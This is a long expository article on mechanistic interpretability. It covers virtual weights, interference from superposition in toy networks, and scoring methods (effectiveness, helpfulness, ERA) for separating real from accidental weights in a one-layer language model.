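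Liu and Deng found clearer effects with a less demanding test. They switched off single autoencoder features and measured the logit of the token that the weights most strongly linked to each one. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a comparable feature without coherent tokens. So output weights can predict a feature's direct effect on a logit, but this doesn't show whether they predict what the model goes on to write.

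### CircuitLens and features that need context

For the remaining features, CircuitLens goes back to individual prompts. It samples about 100 texts per feature across the whole range of activations, so that weaker uses of the feature are included. For each text, it calculates which upstream features contributed to the activation and which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads. It hides the tokens that contributed little, then groups texts with similar sets of contributing upstream features. A language model describes each group from the visible tokens, then combines the descriptions into one in response to a further prompt.

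A feature in layer 12 of Gemma shows why hiding tokens can help. The words on which it was active had no clear general pattern, but there was one in the tokens that contributed through attention, which included "the", "this", "that", "former" and "latter", along with earlier explicit mentions. The feature seems to be about things that the text has already identified, which a list of activating tokens could not have shown.

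The grouping can also separate different uses of one feature. In one group for a layer-21 feature, the feature was active on common words such as "and", "our" and "in", but the upstream features concerned anatomy and joint disease, and the feature helped the model produce the names of body parts. In a second group, the upstream features responded to dashes and expressions containing them. A description based only on the strongest activations would probably mention just the most common use.

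The number of groups partly reflects a setting in the clustering algorithm. For a feature active on colour words, the usual setting separated white clothes from green or black boxes and bags, and left white flowers and a grey mouse as outliers. A slightly looser setting put them all in one group, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues considered the clearer interpretation. At the usual setting, features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. These averages suggest that context matters more after the first layer, but they are not counts of separate circuits.

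CircuitLens depends on its dataset much more than WeightLens does. The table gives average scores over the same ten layers of Gemma. The baselines score lower on clarity here than in the WeightLens comparison, probably because this set includes more features that depend on context.

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
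| The same, with WeightLens tokens added | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens, strongest activations only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct*, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the same data as MaxAct*, CircuitLens was much better on clarity. With the small dataset it only matched MaxAct* on clarity and was worse on the other two measures, though adding the WeightLens tokens made up part of the difference. The two CircuitLens versions sampled their texts differently, so dataset size may not fully explain the gap between them. The small lead in purity is doubtful, because Golimblevskaia and colleagues also published scores for four layers, and in all four the version with the larger dataset had lower purity than both baselines, although it kept its advantage in clarity.

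Virtual weights are informative roughly when one token is enough to activate a feature, and a fixed description can then hold on new prompts. If the feature needs information from other positions, finding where attention gets it requires running the model on real text. Grouping many such prompts can still reveal a general pattern, but only for contexts in the dataset, and it takes about 8 GPU-hours per thousand features, which would be around 3,400 GPU-hours for all of Gemma's transcoder features.

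Arora and colleagues went further in automating prompt-specific descriptions. They grouped neurons by which input tokens affect them and which output tokens they affect, then had one language model describe each group and another predict the effects from the description. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the automatic descriptions predicted input effects about as well as human ones did (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and output effects better (0.81 against 0.65). The descriptions were tested only on the prompts they were meant to explain, so the results don't show that a group plays the same role on other prompts.

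None of these evaluations can measure how many real connections WeightLens discards. A feature without a valid description may depend on context, or it may have useful weights that fall below the outlier threshold. Nobody has a list of the correct weights in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama to check against.

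## Small artificial networks in which the correct weights are known

Researchers can know the correct weights by choosing them first and then training a network too small to represent them exactly. Olah and colleagues did this in an informal note of July 2025. They call the note very preliminary and have low confidence in all its claims.

### What prompted the experiments

The idea came from a one-layer language model that Anthropic researchers studied with a sparse autoencoder in 2023. In such a model, a feature's effect on the logits is almost linear, so each feature has a fixed weight for each token in the vocabulary. For a feature that activates on Hebrew text, a histogram of these weights has a large peak around zero and a much smaller peak to its right, made up of Hebrew characters.

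A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, has no such gap. Tokens typical of base64 tend to have larger weights, but their weights overlap with those of other tokens. Some of this overlap may be useful to the model. For example, "fr" occurs in base64 strings but is also an abbreviation for French.

The researchers also trained a second model that differed only in its random seed. Both models had a feature for Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Both features had high weights to Arabic tokens, but their weights to most other tokens agreed much less. A useful weight should appear in both training runs, whereas an accidental one will probably differ between them.

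### Superposition of weights

Olah had already sketched how such accidents could arise in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Suppose that two layers each have more features than dimensions, and that $W^*_{ij}$ is the ideal weight from feature i in the first layer to feature j in the second. Feature i has the direction $p_i$ and feature j the direction $q_j$. The network has only one small matrix W between the two layers, so it has to add all the ideal weights together in it:

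$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\; q_j\, p_i^{T}$$

To get the virtual weight from feature k to feature l, multiply W by their directions:

$$q_l^{T} W p_k = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(p_i \cdot p_k)(q_j \cdot q_l)$$

If all directions have length 1, the term with i = k and j = l is the ideal weight, and all the other terms are interference. Suppose the only nonzero ideal weight is 1, from feature i to feature j. If another source feature a overlaps with i by 0.2, and another target feature b overlaps with j by 0.2, the accidental weights are 0.2 from a to j, 0.2 from i to b, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from a to b.

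By 2025, Olah and colleagues doubted that weights always add up in this way. Their counterexample is a network that has to double two features using only one dimension. It can represent the features in opposite directions and double both with a single weight of 2. The two ideal weights add up to 4, so the shared weight behaves more like their maximum than their sum.

This matters for compressed sensing, one possible way to recover the ideal weights, because the technique assumes that the compression is linear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that compressed sensing uses sparse optimisation to recover a vector with few nonzero entries from far fewer measurements than it has entries. The number of measurements needed grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries, apart from a logarithmic factor.

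### Copying 100 features through 20 dimensions

The first artificial network is one that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study feature directions:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}W x + b)$$

The input x consists of 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time. W compresses them into 20 dimensions, $W^T$ expands them again, and the network has to reproduce its input. Olah and colleagues treat the same equation as a very simple circuit. Each input feature should connect to its own output with a weight of 1 and to every other output with a weight of 0. The correct weights therefore form the identity matrix, and the network's virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^{T}W$.

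U can't equal the identity matrix, because it passes through only 20 dimensions. We can calculate the minimum interference. Suppose all 100 weights on the diagonal are 1. The eigenvalues of U then add up to 100, and at most 20 of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squares of all the entries of U have the same sum. The diagonal accounts for 100 of it, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 weights that should be zero. Their root-mean-square size is therefore at least 0.20 for any arrangement of the features.

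Olah and colleagues plotted a histogram of the trained network's weights and coloured each weight by its effect on the loss. The histogram looked much like the one for the Hebrew feature. They also trained a second network from a different seed. The correct weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the accidental weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

The resemblance shows that interference can produce the patterns from 2023, but it doesn't prove that it did so in the language model. The researchers also chose a setting that looked similar, including stopping training early. In fully trained networks, the accidental weights became more structured. When each feature was active a quarter of the time, the feature directions formed pentagons, as in the 2022 work, with angles of 72 and 144 degrees between them. For directions of length 1, these angles give accidental weights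 of 0.31 and −0.81. Two training runs can also settle on the same arrangement, in which case comparing seeds would not reveal the interference.

### A circuit with weak connections

In the copying network, the correct weights are all meant to be 1, so a simple cutoff by size finds most of them. The base64 feature suggested that real models are less convenient. Olah and colleagues therefore designed a second network to approximate a more complicated circuit:

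$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

The matrix A holds the correct weights between 128 inputs and 128 outputs. It has eight blocks of 16 inputs and 16 outputs, with no connections between blocks. Within a block, about one weight in ten is nonzero, with a random value between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 correct connections out of 16,384 possible ones. Every entry of v is −0.1, so an output stays off unless its total input exceeds 0.1. Each input is active 30 percent of the time.

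The trained network squeezes the 128 inputs into 16 dimensions and then expands them:

$$h = W_{down}\,x, \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{up}\,h + b), \qquad U = W_{up}W_{down}$$

It needs two separate matrices because A, unlike the identity matrix, isn't symmetric. About a tenth of the correct weights are below 0.1, which makes them easy to confuse with accidental ones. The histogram of U showed that correct and accidental weights overlapped in size.

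This outcome took some tuning. Olah and colleagues wanted the overlap and a partial disagreement between training runs. They also wanted both to persist when training continued to convergence, but didn't achieve this. When Arora and colleagues rebuilt the network from the note's description, they tried various settings and found that the patterns appeared reliably if they kept $W_{down}$ frozen during training. The toy model is therefore useful as a test case for separating overlapping weights, but it provides little evidence of how common such overlap is.

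### Two definitions of an interference weight

The note defines interference in two ways. Under definition 1, an observed weight is the sum of an ideal weight and an interference weight:

$$U = U_{ideal} + U_{interference}$$

The ideal weights are those the network would have if it could set every virtual weight freely, without the bottleneck. Definition 2 uses the change in the loss when a researcher sets one weight to zero and leaves the rest alone:

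$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U)$$

The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. Definition 1 can split one weight into two parts, while definition 2 puts the whole weight in one category.

A simple case shows where they disagree. Suppose the network minimises squared error, only one source is active, and its ideal weight to a target is u\* but its observed weight is u. The error is (u − u\*) times the source's activation with the weight in place and −u\* times the activation without it. Removing the weight therefore changes the loss by

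$$u^{*2} - (u - u^*)^2 = u\,(2u^* - u)$$

times the average squared activation. So if both weights are positive, the observed weight helps as long as it is less than twice the ideal one.

| Ideal weight | Observed weight | Interference under definition 1 | Relative change in loss after removal | Category under definition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.91 | Real |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.15 | Interference |
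| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Interference (irrelevant) |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 | Interference |

The top row is an example of shrinkage, one of the ways Olah and colleagues say the learned weights differ from the ideal ones. Freeing every weight would restore the missing 0.3, but it could also introduce connections that the compressed network never represented, as in the third row. Someone who wants to know what the trained network does would probably prefer definition 2 in both cases.

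The definitions can also disagree when accidental weights cancel. Suppose two sources are always active together and have accidental weights of 0.3 and −0.3 into a target that should be off. Removing only the negative weight falsely activates the target, so that weight is real under definition 2. Under definition 1, both weights are interference, and removing both does no harm. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found a similar case in a small network trained to compute absolute values, where one neuron strongly inhibits a feature just when another neuron's interference would falsely raise it. This inhibition lowers the loss, but it would be unnecessary in a network with enough neurons.

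### Why neither definition is practical for a large model

Both definitions require work on every pair of features. For definition 1, a researcher has to store all the virtual weights and train them on a large amount of data. The nearly 50 trillion virtual weights in the largest dictionary for Anthropic's 18-layer model would take up about 100 terabytes at two bytes each. For definition 2, the researcher has to measure the loss again for every weight, which would take about 1,600 years at a thousand weights per second. Olah and colleagues worry that dictionaries will eventually need billions of features. A dictionary with a hundred times as many features has ten thousand times as many virtual weights.

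Definition 1 has further problems in a real model. Dictionary features often respond to more than one thing, so training may slightly favor keeping some of the interference. If training can change several matrices at once, it may also change the features themselves and use the extra capacity to create new superposition. Olah and colleagues suggest learning which virtual weights to keep, with a small penalty for each, instead of retraining them all.

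Definition 2 is at least feasible for a small sample of weights in a large model. Researchers could use such a sample to check scores that take less compute. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also uses this definition for a trained language model.

### Comparing four cheap scores

Olah and colleagues tested four such scores on their artificial networks: the size of the virtual weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. For comparison, they ranked the weights by how much removing each one raised the loss, which is the best possible ranking by this standard.

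The researchers first plotted precision against recall for the top-ranked weights. Precision is the share of the kept weights that are real, and recall is the share of all real weights that are kept. Recall counts a vital connection and a barely useful one equally, so the researchers also plotted precision against what they call loss gain, the sum of the loss effects of the kept weights.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose there are ten real weights, and removing one of them raises the loss by 0.01 while removing any of the others raises it by 0.0002. A score that finds only the first weight has a recall of 10 percent but captures 85 percent of the total increase in loss. Olah and colleagues considered the scores much more promising by the second measure, which suggests that the scores miss many real weights but tend to find the important ones.

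Olah and colleagues calculated loss gain by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time. It therefore doesn't account for how weights work together, and it doesn't measure the performance of a network that keeps only the selected weights. In the example of the cancelling weights, the −0.3 contributes to the loss gain even if the selection omits the 0.3 that it cancels.

Arora and colleagues raise this objection and add the missing test. They removed every weight outside the top k at once and measured the resulting network's loss for different values of k. They also added two kinds of gradient-based method. Expected Gradients estimates a weight's importance from the slope of the loss at random points between removing the weights and keeping them at full strength. Matryoshka Attribution, their own method, repeatedly picks a random k, keeps roughly the k weights with the highest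 scores, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss.

Both did far better than the four scores that take little compute, and nearly as well as the ideal ranking when judged by effects on loss. They were also much better at finding the nonzero entries of A, a harder standard because a random ranking would have a precision of only about 1 percent. In the new test, one version of Matryoshka Attribution produced a network with a lower loss than the full one, so the weights at the bottom of its ranking were harmful when taken together in this toy model.

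These methods should not necessarily replace ERA in a large model, because they require a score for every virtual weight, while ERA requires statistics only for pairs of features that coactivate.

The harder network is also an odd test for ERA, because its inputs are independent. When an output is on, an unrelated input is also on about 30 percent of the time, and its average activation is 0.15. The average for an input that drives the output may be several times higher when the output is on, but these averages vary far more in a language model. For a single target in the toy network, ERA will therefore often rank the sources in much the same order as their raw weights would. The experiment doesn't include the large, unused weights that ERA was meant to remove.

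### When features depend on one another

In an appendix, Olah and colleagues trained a network on dependent features. The features are split into two sets of 100, and each input activates two random features from just one set. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. This fits the expectation that training does little to separate features that never occur together. A score based on coactivation should remove these weights well, but the published comparison of scores doesn't include this network.

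Overlap between feature directions can also be useful when the features are correlated, as in the autoencoders studied in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). If two features tend to occur together, giving them similar directions lets each one reinforce the other's reconstruction, in proportion to the variance they share. Networks with a ReLU learn such directions if the bottleneck is narrow or if training penalises large weights, and features with related meanings then form clusters.

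An off-diagonal weight in a copying network can therefore be useful. The identity matrix is still the ideal, so the weight between two correlated features is interference under definition 1. But if removing it would raise the loss, it is real under definition 2. Many features in language are correlated, so results from independent features probably overstate how neatly weights divide into useful and accidental ones.

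### Can researchers ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues describe interference weights as essentially noise, which training would remove if the network had enough room. They work mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and for that they care most about the real weights. They think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these matter much less, but they aren't fully convinced and write that the claim needs serious scrutiny. They think the answer may determine whether a whole model can be analysed through its weights.

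There is a plausible reason for their optimism. The weights responsible for a goal or skill that a model learned in training should usually have lowered the training loss, so they should count as real under definition 2, even if the goal is bad.

However, definition 2 averages over data. If a weight changes the loss by 1 on one input in a million, its average effect is 0.000001, which is a hundredth of the cutoff in the toy experiments. The weights of a mechanism for a rare but dangerous situation could therefore seem irrelevant.

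Adversarial examples are a more direct objection, because an attacker can choose inputs that are unlike the training data. Suppose a target in the copying network has accidental weights of size 0.2 from all 99 other features. Changing each of those features by 0.05, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, raises the target's input by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, about as much as the target feature itself contributes at full strength.

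Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this link in copying networks of the same size. They trained 30 networks on data with different levels of sparsity, then attacked them with input changes of up to 10 percent of the average input's length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip when features formed opposite pairs. Training networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference in $W^{T}W$ as the robust one. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of network and found that robust networks represent fewer features and that the ones they drop have higher average interference.

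The evidence from larger networks is less clear. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct robust versions of an image classifier more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't change superposition directly to test whether robustness changed as a result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. If the task is simple relative to the network's capacity, the number of features can increase instead.

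Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small linear classifier from its weights and compared it with the attacks that a standard search found. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match alone doesn't establish that superposition is the cause, because the same calculation gives the best attack on any linear classifier, with or without superposition. The transfer of attacks between networks is stronger evidence. Attacks on one network worked on another 5 percent of the time when the two arranged their features differently, and up to 98 percent of the time when the arrangements were similar. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

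These attacks adjust inputs by tiny continuous amounts. A user of a language model can only choose tokens, which makes it harder to push many features slightly in chosen directions. But unusual text can still activate features in combinations absent from the training data. Researchers may be able to set interference weights aside when they want to know what a model has learned, but not when they want to rule out a harmful response to any possible prompt.

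## A one-layer language model with every virtual weight written out

Nobody knows the correct weights for a trained language model, but if the model is small enough, researchers can write out every virtual weight and measure how the loss changes when they remove one. Turner, Wu and Batson did this with a one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. To their knowledge, they were the first to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

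### Six families of weights

The transformer has 2.9 million parameters, about three quarters of them in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream and one attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context length is 1,024 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and its loss was still falling when they stopped.

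They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to reproduce the MLP, and left the attention heads as they were. The model's inputs are tokens and positions, because it adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding. That makes 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions). Since the model has no normalisation, every direct connection between inputs, features and logits is a fixed product of matrices:

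| Source | Target | Route | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Logit | Residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Residual stream | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Logit | Residual stream | 16.8 million |
| Token or position | Logit | Each of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Each of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Token or position | Attention score in each head | 104.9 million |

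The total is 331,350,016 weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The weights in the bottom row determine where the heads attend, which an attribution graph treats as fixed. No family of weights connects one feature to another, because the model has only one MLP.

The expanded model gives the same output as the original if it includes a correction for the transcoder's error on each token. Turner and colleagues didn't score that correction.

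These weights can't vary independently. The 21 million direct weights from inputs to logits are products of vectors with 256 entries, and training can adjust only about 2.1 million numbers in those vectors. Changing one token's output vector changes that token's weights from all 5,120 inputs at once, so a weight can become large even if it is useless.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The training data includes some academic paper titles in capital letters, which contain the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E". Its logits are the sum of contributions from three paths. "E" has the highest total because all three paths raise it to some extent, although each gives its largest boost to a different token: the direct path from the current token and position to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION".

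The direct path contains a more puzzling connection. Ignoring position, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", the ending of words such as "solutions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training set.

A weight like this might reflect something the model learned that isn't obvious to a person, or it might be a by-product of fitting thousands of tokens into 256 dimensions. The weight's size isn't enough to tell which, so Turner and colleagues measured two other things, which they call effectiveness and helpfulness.

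### Effectiveness

The effectiveness of a weight is an estimate of how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. The change is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is expressed in nats, the same unit as the model's loss when the loss uses natural logarithms.

Let a be the list of changes that a weight makes to the logits on one token of text, and let p be the model's output probabilities there. The estimate is

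$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of the changes when each logit counts in proportion to its probability. A variance is appropriate here because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were.

Many weights affect only one logit, which makes the formula simple. If the source has activation s and the weight is w, the change is sw for the target token j and zero for all others. A quantity that equals sw with probability $p_j$ and is otherwise zero has a variance of $(sw)^2 p_j(1-p_j)$, so

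$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

When the source is the current token, s is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere. When the source is a feature, s is the feature's activation. For a weight through an attention head, s is the head's total attention to the source token.

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. It is close to zero if the target token is very unlikely whenever the source is active, because even a big change in the token's logit then barely changes its probability. It is also close to zero if the token is nearly certain.

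A weight into a feature affects the output only indirectly. To calculate the weight's effectiveness, Turner and colleagues square the counterfactual change in the feature's activation, calculated the same way as when scoring inhibitors, and multiply the result by the variance of the feature's effects on the logits. If a feature raised the logits of all plausible tokens equally, its incoming weights would therefore have an effectiveness of zero.

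For weights that affect attention scores, the calculation tracks how attention shifts between positions. If a position receives 30 percent of a head's attention and a weight contributes 2 to its score, removing the weight cuts the position's share to 5.5 percent, and the other positions get the rest. This shift matters only if the positions have different effects on the logits or features. The estimate is rougher than those for the other families of weights because it treats repeated occurrences of a token in the same text as independent.

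Effectiveness takes fairly little compute to calculate for weights into logits because, as with ERA, the weight stays outside the average and one pass through the data covers all pairs. The researchers scored the whole model on about 537 million tokens and found that a modified version of ERA gave quite similar results.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness, unlike effectiveness, distinguishes a weight that improves the predictions from one that makes them worse. It is the change in loss from definition 2 in the toy experiments, so it is negative for a weight whose removal lowers the loss.

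For weights into a logit, there is an exact formula. The loss on one token of text is $\log Z - z_t$, where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct token t and Z is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over the vocabulary. Removing a contribution of sw from logit j multiplies $e^{z_j}$ by $e^{-sw}$. That term makes up a share $p_j$ of the sum, so Z shrinks by a factor of $1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})$. If j happens to be the correct token, the loss also rises by sw because its logit has dropped. Together,

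$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}[j=t]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[j=t]$ is 1 if the target token is the correct one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a weight contributes sw = 2 to a token's logit. The table shows both measures on a single token of text, for a very unlikely target and a quite likely one. The probabilities are computed with the weight in place.

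| Probability of the target | Effectiveness | Helpfulness if the target is correct | Helpfulness if another token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | +2.00 | −0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | +1.70 | −0.30 |

The contribution to the logit is the same in both rows, but it is about 210 times as effective for the likely token. Without the weight, the likely token's probability would be 0.055 instead of 0.3. The unlikely token's probability would be 0.00014 instead of 0.001, which hardly matters unless that token turns out to be correct.

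Whether a weight helps on average depends on how often its target is correct. In the bottom row, a correct target gains 1.70 nats and an incorrect one loses 0.30, so the weight helps on average if the target is correct more than 15 percent of the time. In the top row, the threshold is about once in 2,300 cases. A weight to a target that never follows the source, such as "utions" after "IN", can only do harm, but the loss per instance is less than a thousandth of a nat if the probability is 0.001.

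The two measures are closely related. When sw is small, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) \approx w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(\mathbf{1}[j=t] - p_j)\big] + \text{effectiveness}(w)$$

The expectation compares how often the target follows the source with how often the model predicts that it will. If training could adjust each of these virtual weights separately until the loss stopped falling, the two would match and the expectation would be zero. Removing a weight would then never lower the loss. A harmful weight can persist only if training hasn't finished or if changing it would alter other weights that matter more.

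The same approximation helps explain why harmful weights tend to have small effects. The gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit is the token's probability, $p_j$, so training does very little to lower the logit of a wrong token with a probability of 0.001. It corrects a weight much more strongly if that weight often gives a wrong token a high probability.

Measuring a weight's helpfulness takes a lot of data, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and the average is close to zero. There is also no simple formula for weights into features or attention scores, so the researchers had to run the model with the weight removed. They averaged over the whole training set for their examples, and over 1 billion tokens for a random sample of weights from the whole model.

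### Sorting the weights from "IN"

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, with about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the direct weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" disappeared from the top of the list and "E" moved up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. The most effective weights all pointed to upper-case continuations, as expected for a token that occurs mainly in text written in capitals.

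The weight between "IN" and "utions" is the clearest single case of interference in the model because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. Both are tokens in the model's own vocabulary, and the weight between them follows directly from the model's parameters. A strange weight between two transcoder features could instead be due to a bad transcoder.

Across all the direct weights from "IN", size was only weakly related to helpfulness. The weights are roughly normally distributed, and a typical one is about a third as large as the largest. Effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, and its median is 10,000 times smaller than its maximum, so it is much better than size for picking out a few important weights. However, no gap separates effective weights from ineffective ones, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

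### Three features with different problems

Raw virtual weights are sometimes enough to describe a feature correctly. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights point to the Chinese full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. (Characters that aren't in the vocabulary take several byte tokens each.) Its strongest negative weights lower the logits of Latin-script tokens such as "European" and "fran". The large weights are also quite effective, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

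Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list because they are ineffective as well as harmful. But some of the feature's most harmful weights are highly effective, so those remain mixed with the helpful ones.

The arithmetic above suggests how that can happen. If a weight raises a plausible token's probability from 0.055 to 0.3 but the token is correct only 10 percent of the time, the weight is both effective and harmful. A feature that responds to several languages could easily have such weights, since a continuation that is likely in French may be unlikely in Spanish. Turner and colleagues don't say whether this is the cause here.

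The third feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, and its 50 strongest activations all fall within repeated declarations in computer code, such as lists of class members in Java or C#. Among its direct weights from tokens and positions, the largest positive weights come from positions, which suggests that the feature responds to where a token is in the text. The weight from the newline token is positive but small. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, though some of these weakly activate the feature.

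The position weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues compared the contributions in 271 contexts and found that when one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993 on average. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30 percent of the input the feature needs to become active.

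Attention to earlier tokens controls the feature. The heads detect the kind of code, and negative direct weights on other whitespace tokens restrict the response to newlines. In code, newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar things, such as "public" and a closing parenthesis followed by a semicolon, so they receive similar amounts of input from attention. The negative direct weights mean that the other whitespace tokens need more of this input to activate the feature. Suppose the feature becomes active at an input of 10 and attention supplies 11 on both a newline and a space. If the space's direct weight is −3, its total is 8 and the feature stays off.

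Sorting by effectiveness pointed towards this explanation, since it put the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight at the top. But the researchers also had to work out how the direct and attention inputs combine on real text, because a list of single weights wouldn't have shown that the position inputs cancel.

### Helpful and harmful weights in the whole model

To check whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights necessarily had a helpfulness near zero. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

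Weight size was a much poorer guide. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of sizes, and the largest weights were reliably helpful only in some families.

The researchers then removed weights from the expanded model in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to compute the scores:

| Share of weights kept | Weights remaining | Rise in loss (nats) |
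|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38, while guessing all 4,096 tokens with equal probability would give 8.32. Removing 70 percent of the weights loses about 0.2 percent of the model's improvement over uniform guessing, and removing 85 percent loses about 1.4 percent. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. Among the separate families of weights, the only exception was the negative weights from features to logits.

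Effectiveness is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, two classic pruning methods that rank a network's parameters by the curvature of the loss. Virtual weights, however, aren't parameters of the original model. A researcher can easily delete the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the expanded model, but can't get the same result by setting a single number to zero in the original.

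Even the pruned model is too large to read. It has 50 million weights, about 17 times as many as the original one-layer transformer has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1 percent of all the virtual weights, about as many as the transformer has parameters, the model performed much worse.

### How many weights are helpful?

A better score might let us remove more weights. To estimate the limit, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled weights. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6 percent of them, zero for 12.7 percent because they had no effect, and negative for the remaining 40 percent or so. Even if we count only weights whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero, tens of percent were helpful, which implies tens of millions of helpful connections among 331 million weights.

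Most of these weights do very little. The model's whole advantage over guessing, divided evenly among all the virtual weights, would be 0.000000015 nats per weight. When contributions are this small, whether a weight helps or hurts mostly depends on whether the target follows the source slightly more or less often than the model predicts, so a nearly even split isn't surprising. Some small overlaps may also be useful because the features are correlated, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found in autoencoders, although Turner and colleagues don't offer that explanation.

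There were nearly as many harmful weights as helpful ones, but their combined effect was about one-thirteenth as large. In the sample, 2.43 percent of all weights accounted for 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent. In the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

The figure of 8 million is an estimate from fewer than 200 sampled weights, removed one at a time. It makes a readable model seem much closer, since it is less than three times the number of original parameters. If the effects of removing weights added up, scaling the sample to the whole model would give a total positive helpfulness of roughly 6 nats. Losing the missing 10 percent would then increase the loss by about 0.6 nats, far more than the 0.07-nat increase from removing 85 percent of the weights in order of effectiveness. By the same reasoning,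 removing all the harmful weights would reduce the loss by about 0.5 nats. Nobody has removed these weights together to find out how they interact.

### Why the choice of units may matter more than the score

Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of ranking these weights would do much better than effectiveness. Ranking by effectiveness already lets them remove all but a few tens of percent of the weights before the loss rises noticeably, and a similar share of the weights appear to be helpful. They think the main obstacle is the basis, the set of units between which they calculate the weights.

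The number of weights needed to express a rule depends on the basis. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 tokens end French words and 300 tokens often begin the next French word. If the model learns that any token in the first group makes every token in the second more likely, the rule takes 200 × 300 = 60,000 weights. All of them may be helpful, so a perfect score would keep them all. With an extra unit for "a French word has just ended", the same rule takes 200 weights into the unit and 300 out of it, or 500 in total. This is 120 times fewer, and nothing the model uses has been removed.

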